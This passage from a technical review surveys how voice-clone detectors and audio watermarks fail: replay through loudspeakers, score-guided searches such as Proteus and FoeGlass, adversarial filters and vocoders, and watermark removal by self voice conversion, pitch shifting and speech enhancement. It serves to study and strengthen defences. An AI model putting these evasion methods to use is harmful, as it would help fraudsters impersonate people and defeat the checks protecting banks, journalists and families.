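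These EERs can't be compared with Neural Defend's 16.29%, because He and colleagues count replayed genuine speech as an attack and Selvarajan and colleagues count it as genuine. Both choices are reasonable, depending on the use. Nobody has a good reason to play a recording when logging in to a bank by voice or consenting to have their voice cloned. But a journalist who receives a phone recording of a politician's speech played over loudspeakers wants to know whether the politician said the words.

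The detector from He and colleagues was much less accurate at telling replayed clones from replayed people. Its F1 score on this task was 69% on the unfamiliar part of EchoFake and only 40% on ReplayDF, which it had not trained on. The F1 score combines the share of replayed clones that the detector recognises with the share of its "replayed clone" verdicts that are right.

They also recorded about 185,000 replayed clones in Chinese, using 22 speech generators and 90 pairs of playback and recording devices. A version trained on part of this collection detected 97% of replayed clones from unfamiliar generators, 83% of those from unfamiliar devices, and 74% when both were unfamiliar. New devices lowered detection more than new generators. This is a problem for defenders, who can download most new generators but can't collect every loudspeaker and phone.

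### Ordinary audio processing

An attacker can also alter a recording with compression, echo, background noise or other everyday processing. *Proteus* (Müller, Bukkapatnam and Ahmed, 2026) describes how the vendor Resemble AI searches for combinations that mislead its own commercial detector. The program, also called Proteus, applies a chain of processing steps to a recording, sends the result to the detector and reads the score. It keeps the chains that change the score most and adds another step to each.

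The attacker in this test is an optimiser, because the search depends on the detector's responses. But any blind editor could make the same edits, so a person who finds a good chain of edits can pass it on to people who have never queried the detector.

Proteus discards a variant before querying the detector if speech-recognition software can no longer transcribe the words accurately or if the voice no longer resembles the speaker's. In the published run, it started with four genuine and four synthetic clips, produced 17,405 variants, and discarded 72% of them, leaving 4,847.

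The detector's score runs from 0 for genuine to 1 for synthetic. All of the 100 largest score changes affected genuine speech. One chain of only two processing steps raised a genuine clip's score by 0.99, turning a confident "genuine" into a confident "synthetic". Some steps had little effect on their own but made the next step far more effective, so testing each kind of processing separately would have missed these weaknesses.

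Müller, Bukkapatnam and Ahmed suspect that the processing leaves traces similar to the glitches of early text-to-speech systems, but they don't know why certain combinations work so well. Adding something that resembles a trace of synthesis may also be easier than removing every real trace.

A false alarm of this kind helps anyone who wants to deny a real recording. Convincing fakes already make it easier for a politician caught on tape to claim the tape is fake, an advantage legal scholars call the "liar's dividend". If the politician's supporters circulate a processed copy, anyone who runs it through a detector may get a result that seems to prove the denial. This works best with clips that spread on social media, where people rarely know which copy is the original. A newsroom or court that has the original file can test that instead.

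Replay had the opposite effect. It made detectors miss fakes but rarely made them misclassify genuine speech. The two results are compatible because the replay studies report averages over whatever equipment the researchers used, while Proteus deliberately searches for the worst cases. A detector can pass 99% of replayed genuine speech and still fail under some combinations of echo and compression.

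Eight clips are a very small sample, and the 4,847 variants are not independent. The developers don't report how many variants changed the detector's verdict. A fake near the decision threshold could pass as genuine after a score change too small to appear among the top 100. Proteus therefore shows that attackers can raise the detector's false alarm rate, but not that fakes are hard to disguise.

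### Searching with the detector's scores

Proteus starts with a finished recording. An attacker can instead keep generating new speech until some of it gets past the detector. *FoeGlass* (Dehdashtian, Seidman and colleagues, 2026) automates this with a language model that chooses what a text-to-speech system says and how it says it. After each clip, the language model receives the detector's score, along with a warning if the clip is too similar to earlier ones. It then uses its record of successes and failures to choose the next input. Nobody edits the audio afterwards, so it contains no traces of tampering.

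The researchers ran this search against eight open detectors with three speech generators, producing 500 clips each time. As a baseline, the same language model chose inputs without seeing any scores. In the most extreme case, a detector missed 2% of the baseline clips and 96% of the clips from the search. That search began with three examples from an earlier attempt. When the search ran without them, the detector still missed 81%.

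Training a detector on a generator's speech gave little protection. One detector trained on speech from the generator VITS missed under 1% of the VITS clips in the ASVspoof 5 data, but it missed 17% of the baseline VITS clips and 74% of the VITS clips from the search. The ASVspoof clips evidently covered only a small part of what VITS can produce.

Not every search succeeded. One detector missed about 4% of the clips from one generator with or without the search. Some detectors already missed at least 96% of the baseline clips from another generator, so the search had little room to improve. In almost all cases, clips found by searching against one detector also fooled the other seven more often than baseline clips did.

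A fraudster has less freedom than this language model, which could change the words freely. Many of its successful clips in one run were about social plans or self-reflection, but someone impersonating a chief executive has to ask for a money transfer in that person's voice. Dehdashtian and colleagues note that they still need to test commercial detectors, so their figures provide little evidence of how well the search would work against the best products.

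### Attacks built with a copy of the detector

Attackers who have a detector's parameters can calculate how each small change to the audio affects the score, so they don't need to guess which changes will help. The calculation uses the same mathematics that developers use to train the detector.

ASVspoof 5 included fakes altered by two filters that researchers had developed in this way. For *Malafide*, Panariello, Ge and colleagues (2023) trained a filter that convolves synthetic speech with a short signal, much as a room does, with the signal chosen to make a particular detector accept the speech. The attacker needs one filter per synthesis method, not one per recording, and can apply it live during a call. When the attacker had full access to the detector, the filters raised the EERs of three detectors from 0.7–3.3% to 12–22%.

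Longer filters added audible reverberation and could spoil the resemblance to the target's voice. The researchers also combined their most robust detector, which had a pretrained wav2vec front end, with speaker verification. A filter trained against that detector raised the combined system's error rate only from 1.46% to 1.57%. The distortion needed to fool the detector probably also interfered with the voice match, which supports using both checks.

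The other filter targets speaker verification rather than synthesis detectors. In *Malacopula*, Todisco, Panariello and colleagues (2024) trained it to make a clone's speaker embedding more similar to the victim's. The altered clones fooled verification software more often, but they sounded worse, and the detector AASIST caught most of them more easily than the unaltered ones.

More recent work changes the speech generator itself. In *Detector-Guided Vocoder Training for Adversarial Text-to-Speech Synthesis*, Cui, Salvi and colleagues (2026) trained a vocoder further, adding a penalty whenever a detector recognised its output as synthetic. They did not update the detector. The finished vocoder needs no extra processing and runs as fast as before.

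The attack raised the equal error rate (EER) of RawNet2, the detector it targeted, from 5.8% to 39.1%. A version of the attack trained against two detectors at once raised RawNet2's EER to 43.9%, close to the 50% of random guessing. Against that version, RawNet2 recognised only about 7% of the fakes at its normal threshold.

Twenty expert listeners also rated the speech from the retrained vocoders as more realistic than speech from the original. Cui, Salvi and colleagues suggest that some of the artefacts detectors use are also unpleasant to hear, so removing them makes speech both harder to detect and more pleasant. If this is right, ordinary work on speech quality will gradually make detection harder, even when developers are not trying to evade it.

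#### Transfer to unseen detectors

Few attackers have a copy of the detector that a bank or platform uses, so most have to develop their attack on another detector and hope it also works on the target. The table compares attacks made with and without a copy of the target detector, using the highest EER that each Malafide filter reached at any length.

| Attack | Detector used in training | EER of that detector | Unseen detector | EER of unseen detector |
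|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malafide filter | AASIST | 0.7% → 13.9% | RawNet2 | 3.3% → 23.9% |
| Malafide filter | AASIST | 0.7% → 13.9% | wav2vec-based | 1.0% → 3.6% |
| Malafide filter | wav2vec-based | 1.0% → 12.3% | AASIST | 0.7% → 0.2% |
| Retrained vocoder | RawNet2 | 5.8% → 39.1% | AASIST | 0.9% → 21.1% |
| Retrained vocoder | RawNet2 and TSSD | 5.8% → 43.9%, 3.4% → 43.3% | AASIST | 0.9% → 23.3% |

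The filters had unpredictable effects on detectors they weren't trained on. One trained on the wav2vec-based detector made AASIST more accurate. The retrained vocoder had a stronger effect on an unseen detector, and targeting a second detector increased that effect only slightly.

The danger to commercial detectors may be smaller than the vocoder results suggest. Cui, Salvi and colleagues trained all three detectors on the same dataset, whose fakes came from the original vocoder, so the "unseen" detector probably relied on much the same traces as the others. None of the three has a pretrained front end, unlike most strong modern detectors. The researchers tested only one text-to-speech system and no telephone transmission, and playback through a loudspeaker often destroys adversarial changes. Still, an EER of 21% on the unseen detector is high enough to make it useless in a call centre.

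### What retraining can recover

A detector that fails on a new kind of fake may not have learned what to look for. In September 2026, Shin, Jung and colleagues tested this in *Tracing and Relearning Detection Evidence in Text-to-Speech Systems* with F5-TTS, an open voice-cloning model. They continued its training, without using any of the detectors they later tested, so that its output became harder to distinguish from real speech that had passed through the same vocoder.

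This raised the EER of a modern open detector, XLS-R SLS, from 15.46% to 19.42% on audiobook recordings from the LibriSpeech collection. About half of the increase came from a change in loudness. The researchers then used a single graphics processor to train the detector further on about 2,600 genuine recordings and the altered model's synthetic versions of them. The EER on LibriSpeech fell to 7.46% when the training recordings came from a different speech collection, and to 1.71% when they came from other LibriSpeech speakers.

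The detector also got better at detecting speech from the original F5-TTS model, although the new training data included none of that speech. The altered speech still contained evidence of synthesis, and the detector learned to find it with a small amount of training.

After the update, the version trained on LibriSpeech did worse on three older benchmarks, and on one of them its EER rose from 2.87% to 8.35%. The version trained on the other collection kept more of its earlier ability. A vendor that quickly updates its detector for one new generator could therefore weaken protection against older ones unless it retests the detector on all of them.

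This is good evidence that retraining works against a new generator, but weaker evidence that it works against an attacker. Shin and colleagues didn't tune the generator to evade the detector or change it again after the detector adapted. Nobody has shown that the same small update would restore detection of Cui, Salvi and colleagues' vocoder.

Retraining on discovered weaknesses has also given promising results. Dehdashtian and colleagues retrained two detectors on clips from their search. One detector's miss rate on ordinary VITS speech apparently fell from 49.6% to 8.2%, compared with 29.6% after training on clips chosen without feedback. (They label these figures accuracy but treat lower numbers as better.) The other detector improved from 15.2% to 0.2%, even though the search had never queried it. But they tested both retrained detectors on ordinary clips and did not run a new search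 against them, which an attacker would try next.

Resemble AI reruns Proteus after each retraining to check whether the old weaknesses are gone and to look for new ones. This is the right procedure, but the company has published no before-and-after figures.

Developers can also build attacks into training from the start. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation*, repeatedly altered the upper frequencies of their training examples in whatever way most degraded the detector's performance, so that it would learn to rely on more robust cues. They then simulated an attacker who knew about this defence and altered only the lower frequencies. The attack raised the detector's EER from 0.53% to 7.93%, and raised that of a detector without the defence from 1.19% to 22.10%.

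The defence helps, but an error rate fifteen times higher is still a serious failure. The simulated attacker could also change only the lower frequencies, so stronger attacks are possible. Tramèr and colleagues' experience with thirteen published defences suggests that outside testers would find a more damaging one.

### Update speed, secrecy and query limits

Shin and colleagues' result suggests that updating a detector takes little computation, but getting the right samples is harder. When a company or research group publishes a new cloning model, a vendor can download it and generate as many fakes as it needs. A criminal group that privately retrains a vocoder publishes nothing, so the vendor depends on recordings that victims report or that another check happens to catch. Until the vendor has those recordings, the attacker has an advantage that more computing power can't remove. None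 of these studies let attacker and defender respond to each other over several rounds, so it is unknown how long the advantage lasts after an update.

Keeping a detector's parameters secret reduces what an attacker can achieve. The wav2vec-based detector had an EER of 12.3% against a filter trained on it, but at most 3.6% against filters trained on other detectors. The gap was smaller for the retrained vocoders, and that attack remained strong without access to the detector. Secrecy probably protects less when a vendor builds a detector on public front ends and datasets that attackers can download, though these studies did not test this directly.

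Limits on queries would have to be strict. In the search that made a detector miss 81% of 500 clips, the language model learned what worked with only about 96 failed clips. Proteus used about 600 queries per starting clip, and a legitimate customer such as a social platform may check that many clips in a minute. Neither study measured how success falls when the attacker has fewer queries or sees only a verdict, not a numerical score. Hiding the score should slow both methods, because they use it to tell a near miss from a complete failure.

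Most fraudsters who call a bank learn only whether the call goes through, not the detector's score, and they may lose an account or a phone number each time they fail. But if the vendor sells the same model through a public API, fraudsters can test clips there and call the bank once one passes. Vendors can make this harder by checking who their customers are and looking for suspicious series of submissions. Hundreds of variants of one recording, as in a Proteus search, would be fairly easy to spot. A FoeGlass search would be harder to spot because it changes the words each time. Neither measure would stop replay, which requires no queries and no copy of the detector.

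## How audio watermarks are embedded and read

A watermark is a trace that the provider of a speech generator deliberately adds to the audio, unlike the accidental traces that detectors depend on. A program called a reader later checks recordings for the watermark.

### Messages and chance matches

Wen, Innuganti and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of 22 watermarking schemes, describe watermarking as a pair of functions. The embedding function E combines the original audio x with a message w, a string of N bits, to give marked audio:

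x_w = E(x, w).

The extraction function EXT takes a recording y of unknown origin and returns N bits, w′ = EXT(y). The reader compares w′ with w and reports a watermark if enough bits agree. Some schemes carry no message, and their readers report only whether the mark is present.

An extraction function returns N bits for any recording, including one that nobody ever marked, so some bits will match by chance. Suppose the message has 16 bits, and each bit extracted from unmarked audio is equally likely to be 0 or 1, independently of the others. The chance of at least τ matches is then

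P(M ≥ τ) = [C(16, τ) + C(16, τ + 1) + … + C(16, 16)] / 2¹⁶,

where M is the number of matching bits and C(16, j) is the number of ways to choose j bits out of 16. Unmarked audio matches all 16 bits once in 65,536 times. There are 16 ways to match exactly 15 bits and 120 ways to match exactly 14, so the chance of at least 14 matches is 137/65,536, or about 0.21%. Among the 999,900 genuine calls in the earlier example, a reader that requires all 16 bits would wrongly flag about 15, and one that requires 14 would wrongly flag about 2,090.

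A provider might still accept 14 matches, because editing and compression damage some bits. The table shows how often the reader recognises marked audio if each bit has a given probability of being wrong, again assuming that errors are independent.

| Bit error rate | All 16 bits match | At least 14 bits match |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 44% | 96% |
| 0.10 | 19% | 79% |
| 0.25 | 1.0% | 20% |
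| 0.50 | 0.0015% | 0.21% |

The bottom row matches the result for unmarked audio. Once an attack has driven the bit error rate to 0.5, each extracted bit is as likely to be wrong as right, and the reader flags marked audio no more often than unmarked audio. Raising the error rate further would make the mark easier to detect, because if every bit were wrong, a reader could recognise the message by inverting them all.

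The calculated false alarm rates are accurate only if unmarked audio gives unbiased bits. San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking*, checked this for WavMark, a scheme that hides 32 bits in each second of sound. On 10,000 genuine recordings, the raw scores centred on about 0.38 instead of 0.5, so the extractor leaned towards reading 0. If, for example, each bit came out as 0 in 70% of cases and the provider had chosen a message of sixteen zeros, unmarked audio would match at least 14 bits about 10% of the time, nearly fifty times the calculated rate. Providers therefore need to measure false alarms on genuine speech as well as calculate them.

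Giving each customer a different message also makes chance matches more common. If the reader accepts any of 1,000 messages, unmarked audio matches one of them exactly about 1.5% of the time. With all 65,536 messages in use, every recording, marked or not, would match some customer's message. A provider that wants to trace individual users therefore needs longer messages or a separate test of whether the recording has a mark.

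### The trade-off between audibility, message length and robustness

A stronger watermark survives more damage but is easier to hear. Watermarks added to finished speech often have only a hundredth to a thousandth of the speech's power, according to *Deep Audio Watermarks Are Shallow* (O'Reilly, Pardo and colleagues, 2025).

A watermark can be stronger without being easier to hear, because people barely notice a quiet sound that coincides with a louder one in the same frequency range, an effect called auditory masking. San Roman and colleagues' AudioSeal watermark has about 17 times the power of WavMark's, relative to the speech. Listeners nevertheless rated speech marked with AudioSeal 77 out of 100 and speech marked with WavMark 72, compared with about 80 for the unmarked originals. The margins of error overlap, so the stronger mark was probably no easier to hear.

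A shorter message leaves more of the signal for each bit, so the embedder can repeat each bit several times. If each copy is wrong 25% of the time, a majority vote over five independent copies is wrong only about 10% of the time. In the 14-of-16 test above, this would raise the share of marked recordings that the reader recognises from 20% to about 77%. Very short clips have less room for repetition, which is one reason their marks are harder to read.

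### AudioSeal

AudioSeal consists of two neural networks, a generator and a detector, which its developers trained together on 4,500 hours of speech. The generator takes a waveform x and produces a second waveform δ of the same length, and the marked audio is x + δ. The detector gives each sample of a recording (16,000 per second) a probability that it carries the mark.

Each round of training uses one-second clips and has four steps:

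1. The generator produces a mark for the clip and adds it.
2. The training program picks five random windows of a tenth of a second. In each one, it restores the unmarked audio (40% of the time), inserts silence (20%), inserts sound from another clip (20%) or changes nothing (20%).
3. The program applies a simulated distortion, such as a filter, noise, echo, a change of speed or MP3 compression. It chooses a distortion more often if the reader currently copes badly with it.
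4. The reader scores every sample, and both networks adjust to reduce their errors.

During training, the detector assigns each audio sample a probability D that the watermark is present there. The penalty is −log D if the mark is present and −log(1 − D) if it is absent. Because this penalty is averaged over all samples, the detector learns where the mark is in a clip as well as whether the clip has one.

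Other penalties keep the mark inaudible. One compares the loudness of the mark and the speech within short time spans and narrow frequency bands, and gives the most weight to places where the mark stands out most. This trains the generator to hide the mark under the loudest parts of the speech.

The reader flags a recording as marked if its average score across the whole recording exceeds 0.5. It has 16 separate outputs for an optional 16-bit message. It averages those outputs over the marked samples and picks the registered message with the fewest differing bits. Registering more messages doesn't raise the false alarm rate, because the test for a mark's presence is separate.

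The extra messages do cause misattribution. With 10,000 possible messages, the reader found the mark and identified the right message in only 56% of clips, averaged over many kinds of editing. In about 12% of the clips where it found a mark, it identified the wrong message. That error rate is far too high to justify accusing a customer of fraud.

Finding the mark is easier. San Roman and colleagues report that AudioSeal's detection was perfectly accurate on unedited audio and averaged 96% over 15 conditions, against 85% for WavMark. Both averages are slightly inflated because the researchers chose the best threshold for each condition after seeing the results. AudioSeal did worst, at 61%, after a filter removed low frequencies, where it puts most of its mark. Results for speed changes conflict. AudioSeal's developers measured 99% accuracy on speech played 25% faster, but *AudioNoisePrints*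 (Tse, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that AudioSeal failed after a one percent change.

Watermarking is also more reliable than artefact detection when genuine recordings have passed through a vocoder. San Roman and colleagues compared AudioSeal with a classifier trained to recognise speech from the generator Voicebox. Both distinguished Voicebox's output from untouched recordings with 100% accuracy. When a vocoder had re-created the genuine recordings, the classifier's accuracy fell to between 70% and 91%, while AudioSeal's stayed at 100%.

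Reading the watermark in individual audio samples could help with partial fakes, which Neural Defend's detector mostly missed when the synthetic part was short. AudioSeal's developers tested ten-second clips with only one second watermarked. They report the overlap between the detected and actual watermarked stretches as 0.99 in one place and 0.80 in another, where 1 is perfect. Both figures are much better than WavMark's 0.35. This only works if the inserted words come from a generator that adds the watermark.

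### Marks made during generation

AudioSeal works on finished speech, so any provider can add it to an existing service. In 2024, Google DeepMind described a similar approach for its own watermark, SynthID, as used in the music generator Lyria. SynthID turns the audio into a spectrogram, adds the mark and converts the result back into sound.

Because the mark is added in a separate step, users of a model with published code can remove that step by changing a few lines (Ren, Yi and colleagues, 2025, *P2Mark*). Other schemes build the mark into generation itself.

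#### In the choice of speech tokens

Many cloning models produce speech as a series of codec tokens. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software uses those probabilities and a random number to pick one. *Robust Distortion-Free Watermark for Autoregressive Audio Generation Models* (Wu, Milis and colleagues, 2025) replaces the random number with one calculated from a secret key and the preceding tokens. Anyone with the key can repeat the calculation and check whether the tokens follow it.

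The watermark reader has only the sound, so it must convert it back into tokens, some of which differ from the originals. In tests with the speech model SpiritLM, 36% to 43% of the tokens changed. Wu and colleagues therefore sort similar tokens into h groups and use the secret number to select a group, from which the software picks a token as usual. Many altered tokens stay in their original group, so the share of mismatches falls to 21% to 23%.

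The watermark reader counts how many tokens belong to the group that the key selects. With h groups, about one in h tokens of unmarked speech matches by chance. If there are ten groups, 200 unmarked tokens would give about 20 matches, and 40 would be very unlikely by chance. Averaged over possible keys, every token keeps its original probability, so the watermark shouldn't lower the quality of the speech.

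#### In the starting noise

Other speech models begin with random noise and refine it step by step into speech. Tse and colleagues found that the finished spectrogram still resembles the noise it started from. The provider can therefore start from a chosen noise pattern and later test whether a recording resembles that pattern more than any of 500 random ones. An unmarked recording would pass this test about once in 501 times.

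This requires no extra computation during generation and, like the token method, adds nothing to the finished sound. Tse and colleagues' method was about 97–98% accurate on unedited speech, slightly below AudioSeal's 100%. When echo was added, their method did no better than guessing, while AudioSeal stayed at 100%. Unlike AudioSeal's developers, they had not included echo in training.

#### In the model's parameters

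Users who download a model can also replace its method of choosing tokens or noise. Ren and colleagues instead put the mark in the parameters of the vocoder or codec decoder, which produces the final sound. They train a small add-on once, combine it with any message the publisher chooses, and merge the result into the component's parameters before release. Every recording the component produces then carries the message, and users have no separate watermarking code to delete.

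A user could train the component further, or swap it for an unmarked one that accepts the same input, so Ren and colleagues go too far in calling the mark impossible to remove. An earlier method trained the speech model itself on marked audio. *Latent Watermarking of Audio Generative Models* (San Roman, 2024) reports that after fine-tuning, a detector still identified the model's output with more than 75% accuracy at a false alarm rate of one in a thousand. Fine-tuning seems to weaken such a mark without erasing it.

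Embedding a mark during generation doesn't necessarily make it more robust. O'Reilly and colleagues note that developers train watermarking vocoders to reproduce the original sound closely, so the mark can't change the pitch, pronunciation or timing of the speech. It ends up as a faint disturbance, much like a mark added afterwards.

### Who can read the marks

If a watermark reader is public, journalists, banks and worried relatives can use it to check recordings. But attackers can also use it to test edited clips, as they can with a public detector. Keeping the reader private denies attackers this feedback, but everyone else must then rely on the provider to check recordings.

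Most companies now take a middle course, letting the public query the reader online but not download it, which keeps its parameters secret. San Roman and colleagues consider it safe to publish the training code and the fact that audio is marked. OpenAI's public tool reports only whether it detected a signal, while Google's Gemini app can name the seconds of a soundtrack that carry a mark. That detail helps an honest user find an inserted passage, but it would also show an attacker where the mark still has to be removed.

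Three large companies state that they watermark generated speech, all of them with SynthID:

- **OpenAI** has marked supported audio from ChatGPT and its API since 31 July 2026, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). This includes speech from GPT‑Live, the model behind ChatGPT's voice mode, as OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) confirms. The public can check files on OpenAI's website, and developers can do so through an API with usage limits.
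- **Google** had marked 60,000 years of audio by May 2026, PPC Land reports. On 7 October, after more than a year of testing with selected users, the company opened its SynthID Detector website to everyone, as Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, describes. The site also recognises marks from OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, and Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* lists Apple as coming soon.
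- **ElevenLabs**, a large voice-cloning provider, began in June 2026 with text-to-speech by free users. ElevenLabs' *Is my audio being watermarked right now?* sets out a plan to extend the marks to all subscriptions and audio products during July. Anyone with an account can use its reader.

Even with the shared technology, a reader may not recognise every mark. ElevenLabs' *How can I check whether a piece of audio was generated* says that Google's verification tools can't yet read ElevenLabs' marks, and ElevenLabs' *Audio detector* says that its reader recognises no other company's. Someone with a suspicious voicemail may therefore have to try several websites.

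A positive result from ElevenLabs' tool doesn't necessarily mean that it found a watermark. If it finds none, it falls back on an ordinary classifier, and it returns a positive result if either test succeeds. ElevenLabs puts the classifier's recall at 80% on unmodified files, with 99% of its positive verdicts correct. Fletcher's announcement of the watermark, *Detecting audio generated by ElevenLabs with SynthID*, promises a high detection rate, few false positives and marks that nobody can copy onto other audio, but gives no figures.

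### What a missing watermark means

A detected watermark is good evidence that a recording passed through a particular company's tools, if the false alarm rate is low and nobody has forged the mark. It doesn't show that anyone intended to deceive, or that the speech imitates a real person, since the voice may be a stock one.

Failing to find a watermark is much less informative than finding one. OpenAI says its tool may miss the company's own audio if the file predates watermarking, comes from a product without it, is too short, or has lost the mark through compression, noise or editing. The speech may also come from another provider, or from an open-weight model that adds no mark. Content made with other companies' models on ElevenLabs' platform generally has no watermark.

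How much a negative result should reassure anyone depends on how many clones carry a mark that the reader can find. Suppose a recording is equally likely to be genuine or cloned, and the reader would find a mark in 30% of clones. After a negative result, the chance that the recording is a clone is

0.5 × 0.7 / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5) ≈ 41%,

ignoring the rare false alarms. If the reader could find a mark in 90% of clones, the chance would fall to about 9%. No such average applies to a criminal who deliberately picks a generator without a watermark, because the reader will find nothing however many other providers mark their speech.

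## Whether watermarks survive removal and forgery

A recording can lose its watermark accidentally on the way to the listener, or someone can remove it deliberately. Özer, Ge and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self Voice Conversion as an Attack against Neural Audio Watermarking* that developers have mostly tested accidental damage and called it an attack, which makes watermarks look more robust than they are. Current watermarks survive most accidental damage, but very few survive software that re-creates the speech. Anyone who has the embedding program can also forge a watermark by adding it to genuine speech.

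### Damage on the way to the listener

Özer and colleagues simulated the effects of sending watermarked recordings over the internet by adding noise, resampling them and compressing them with MP3 or a similar codec. For three recent schemes, AudioSeal, Timbre and WMCodec, the bit error rate rose from zero to between 0.03 and 0.05. If errors are independent, a detector that accepts 14 matching bits out of 16 would still recognise 97% to 99% of these recordings. The bit error rate for VoiceMark, which hides its message among features of the speaker's voice, rose from 0.015 to 0.216, and the same detector would recognise only about 30% of its recordings.

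Test results also depend on how testers set the watermark reader's threshold. *Tokens Change, Structure Endures* (2026) introduces Redwing, a new mark for generated speech, and compares it with older schemes on noisy recordings. When the noise had a hundredth of the speech's power, readers found AudioSeal's mark in at least 97% of recordings, Redwing's in at least 87%, and Timbre's in 31% to 40%. O'Reilly and colleagues found Timbre's mark in every recording at the same noise level, but they chose a new threshold for each kind of damage, while the Redwing comparison kept one threshold per scheme. A reader in real use needs a fixed threshold, as a detector does.

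The choice of threshold may also explain a conflict that matters more for phone fraud: whether AudioSeal's mark survives Opus, a codec used in many internet calls. O'Reilly and colleagues found the mark in every recording after Opus compression. Chu, Chen and Lu (2026), in *SSTMark*, set their threshold on clean speech and found the mark in at most 0.1% of recordings. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Watermark Speech Synthesis Against Model-Driven Reconstruction*, also report 0.1%. If Opus lowers the scores of marked and unmarked recordings alike, only a threshold chosen for Opus-compressed speech can still separate them. The three studies may also have used different Opus settings. All three ran the codec in software, not on real calls, so a bank can't assume that AudioSeal's mark would survive a call to its call centre.

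Neural codecs can remove watermarks whether or not anyone intends it. O'Reilly and colleagues tested four neural codecs that compress speech to very low bit rates. After compression, detectors found the watermarks of AudioSeal, Timbre and two other schemes in at most 7% of recordings, although the speech stayed clear enough for speech-recognition software to transcribe with a character error rate of about 1%. If calling apps adopt such codecs, these watermarks will disappear from ordinary calls without anyone attacking them.

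### Nine schemes and 22 kinds of attack

Wen and colleagues reproduced nine of the 22 schemes they surveyed and tested them against 22 types of attack, ranging from compression to voice cloning, in 109 configurations. Their attacker was a blind editor, as defined earlier, who had marked recordings and sometimes a few unmarked ones, but knew nothing about the scheme and had no access to its reader.

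None of the nine schemes withstood every attack. An attacker needs only one method that works, so the methods that beat all nine matter most. One was simply changing the pitch, after which every scheme decoded fewer than 60% of the watermark's bits correctly, where guessing gives 50%. The speech still scored above 4 out of 5 on a standard quality measure. This weakness seems fixable, because O'Reilly and colleagues found that MaskMark, a scheme outside the nine, survived a pitch change in every recording.

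Replaying audio through a loudspeaker and re-recording it, which makes detectors miss clones, also damages watermarks. In a test by Wen and colleagues, only Timbre and WavMark stayed readable when the microphone was half a metre from the loudspeaker. At 2.5 metres or more, most schemes fell below 60% bit accuracy. The test used just five recordings per scheme, and a fraudster who holds a phone next to a loudspeaker may damage the watermark less.

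After voice conversion, the reader did no better than guessing on any of the seven schemes tested against it. The same was true when text-to-speech systems cloned the voice from a marked recording, with one exception. When the researchers trained a text-to-speech model on many recordings marked with Timbre, the reader recovered nearly 100% of the mark's bits from the model's new speech, evidently because the model had learned the mark as part of the voice.

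Wen and colleagues add that nobody can update the watermark in a file already in circulation. A provider that improves its watermark therefore protects only the speech it generates from then on. Developers of a detector, by contrast, can retrain it after a new attack appears and run it again on old recordings.

### Why re-creating speech removes a mark

Voice-conversion software reduces a recording x to a description of the words, c(x), and a description of the speaker, s(x), sometimes with the pitch as well. A decoder G then builds new speech from these descriptions:

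y = G(c(x), s(x)).

If the recording is watermarked, the software receives x + δ instead of x, where δ is a mark that developers make too faint for listeners to notice. The networks that produce the descriptions c and s have learned to keep what identifies words and speakers and to discard other detail, so c(x + δ) ≈ c(x) and s(x + δ) ≈ s(x). The software therefore produces almost the same speech from either recording, and even a perfect watermark reader couldn't tell the two results apart.

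Özer and colleagues removed watermarks with voice conversion, which normally changes the speaker, by converting each recording into the voice it already had. The result still sounds like the person being impersonated. Their attacker has no access to the watermarking system. The table gives bit error rates, with ranges across the two conversion systems and four vocoders they tried.

| Scheme | Untouched | Internet damage | Vocoder re-synthesis | Voice conversion |
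|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioSeal | 0.000 | 0.032 | 0.48–0.49 | 0.50 |
| WMCodec | 0.000 | 0.034 | 0.52–0.54 | 0.50–0.54 |
| Timbre | 0.000 | 0.045 | 0.01–0.19 | 0.49–0.50 |
| VoiceMark | 0.015 | 0.216 | 0.02–0.06 | 0.50 |

After conversion, all four watermark readers did no better than chance. Speech-recognition software still recognized the words almost as accurately, with a word error rate of 11.4% on the original recordings and 11.5% and 12.0% on the converted ones. Predicted listener ratings of the sound quality also barely changed. The converted voices did lose some resemblance to the speaker, scoring 0.86 with one conversion system and 0.75 with the other, where 1 is a perfect match. That could matter to a fraudster who needs to convince the victim's family.

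A vocoder does less damage to some marks because it rebuilds the sound from a spectrogram, which holds much more acoustic detail than a description of words and speaker. Timbre and VoiceMark stayed largely readable after passing through a vocoder. Developers had trained Timbre on sound rebuilt from spectrograms and VoiceMark on simulated voice cloning, but neither kind of training helped against voice conversion. But when the vocoded recordings also suffered internet damage, bit error rates rose to between 0.19 and 0.34 for Timbre and between 0.32 and 0.37 for VoiceMark. At an error rate of 0.33, a detector that needs 14 of 16 bits to be correct would recognise about one marked recording in sixteen.

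### Speech enhancement

A watermark is, in effect, faint noise added to speech, so software that cleans up noisy recordings might remove it. *The Vulnerability of Neural Audio Watermarks Under Speech Enhancement* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six watermarks against six enhancement systems. One of the watermarks was Perth, which Resemble AI's text-to-speech model Chatterbox adds by default. The attacker had a single watermarked file and no knowledge of the watermarking scheme. The researchers set each detector to flag about 1% of unmarked recordings, and counted a watermark as removed if the detector found it in 10% or fewer of the marked recordings after enhancement.

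The outcome depended on how the enhancement system works:

- **Conventional systems** learn to subtract noise from the input. On otherwise clean recordings, readers still found 98% or more of the marks on average. A watermark apparently looks too unlike the street noise and hiss in the training data for these systems to remove it.
- **Generative systems that work on spectrograms** redraw the speech according to what clean speech usually looks like. They left clean recordings almost unchanged, and readers found about 93% of the marks. If the input was noisy, the systems had to redraw far more of it, and four of the six marks fell to 4% or less.
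- **Generative systems built on language models** turn the recording into tokens and generate clean speech from those. They removed five of the six marks almost completely, even from clean recordings.

AlignMark lasted longest. It is stronger than the other marks and follows the harmonics of the voice, so a system that recreates the harmonics tends to recreate the mark too. Even so, one of the two language-model systems reduced it to 9.5%, and the other to 28%. Because it is stronger, AlignMark also changes the speech noticeably more than the other five marks do.

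These results are fairly reassuring about conventional noise removal in headsets and conferencing software. But a calling app that used language-model enhancement would erase most watermarks, even for users who only wanted clearer sound. Zhong and colleagues note that such enhancement alters the speaker's timbre somewhat, so an impersonator who used it would also lose some of the likeness.

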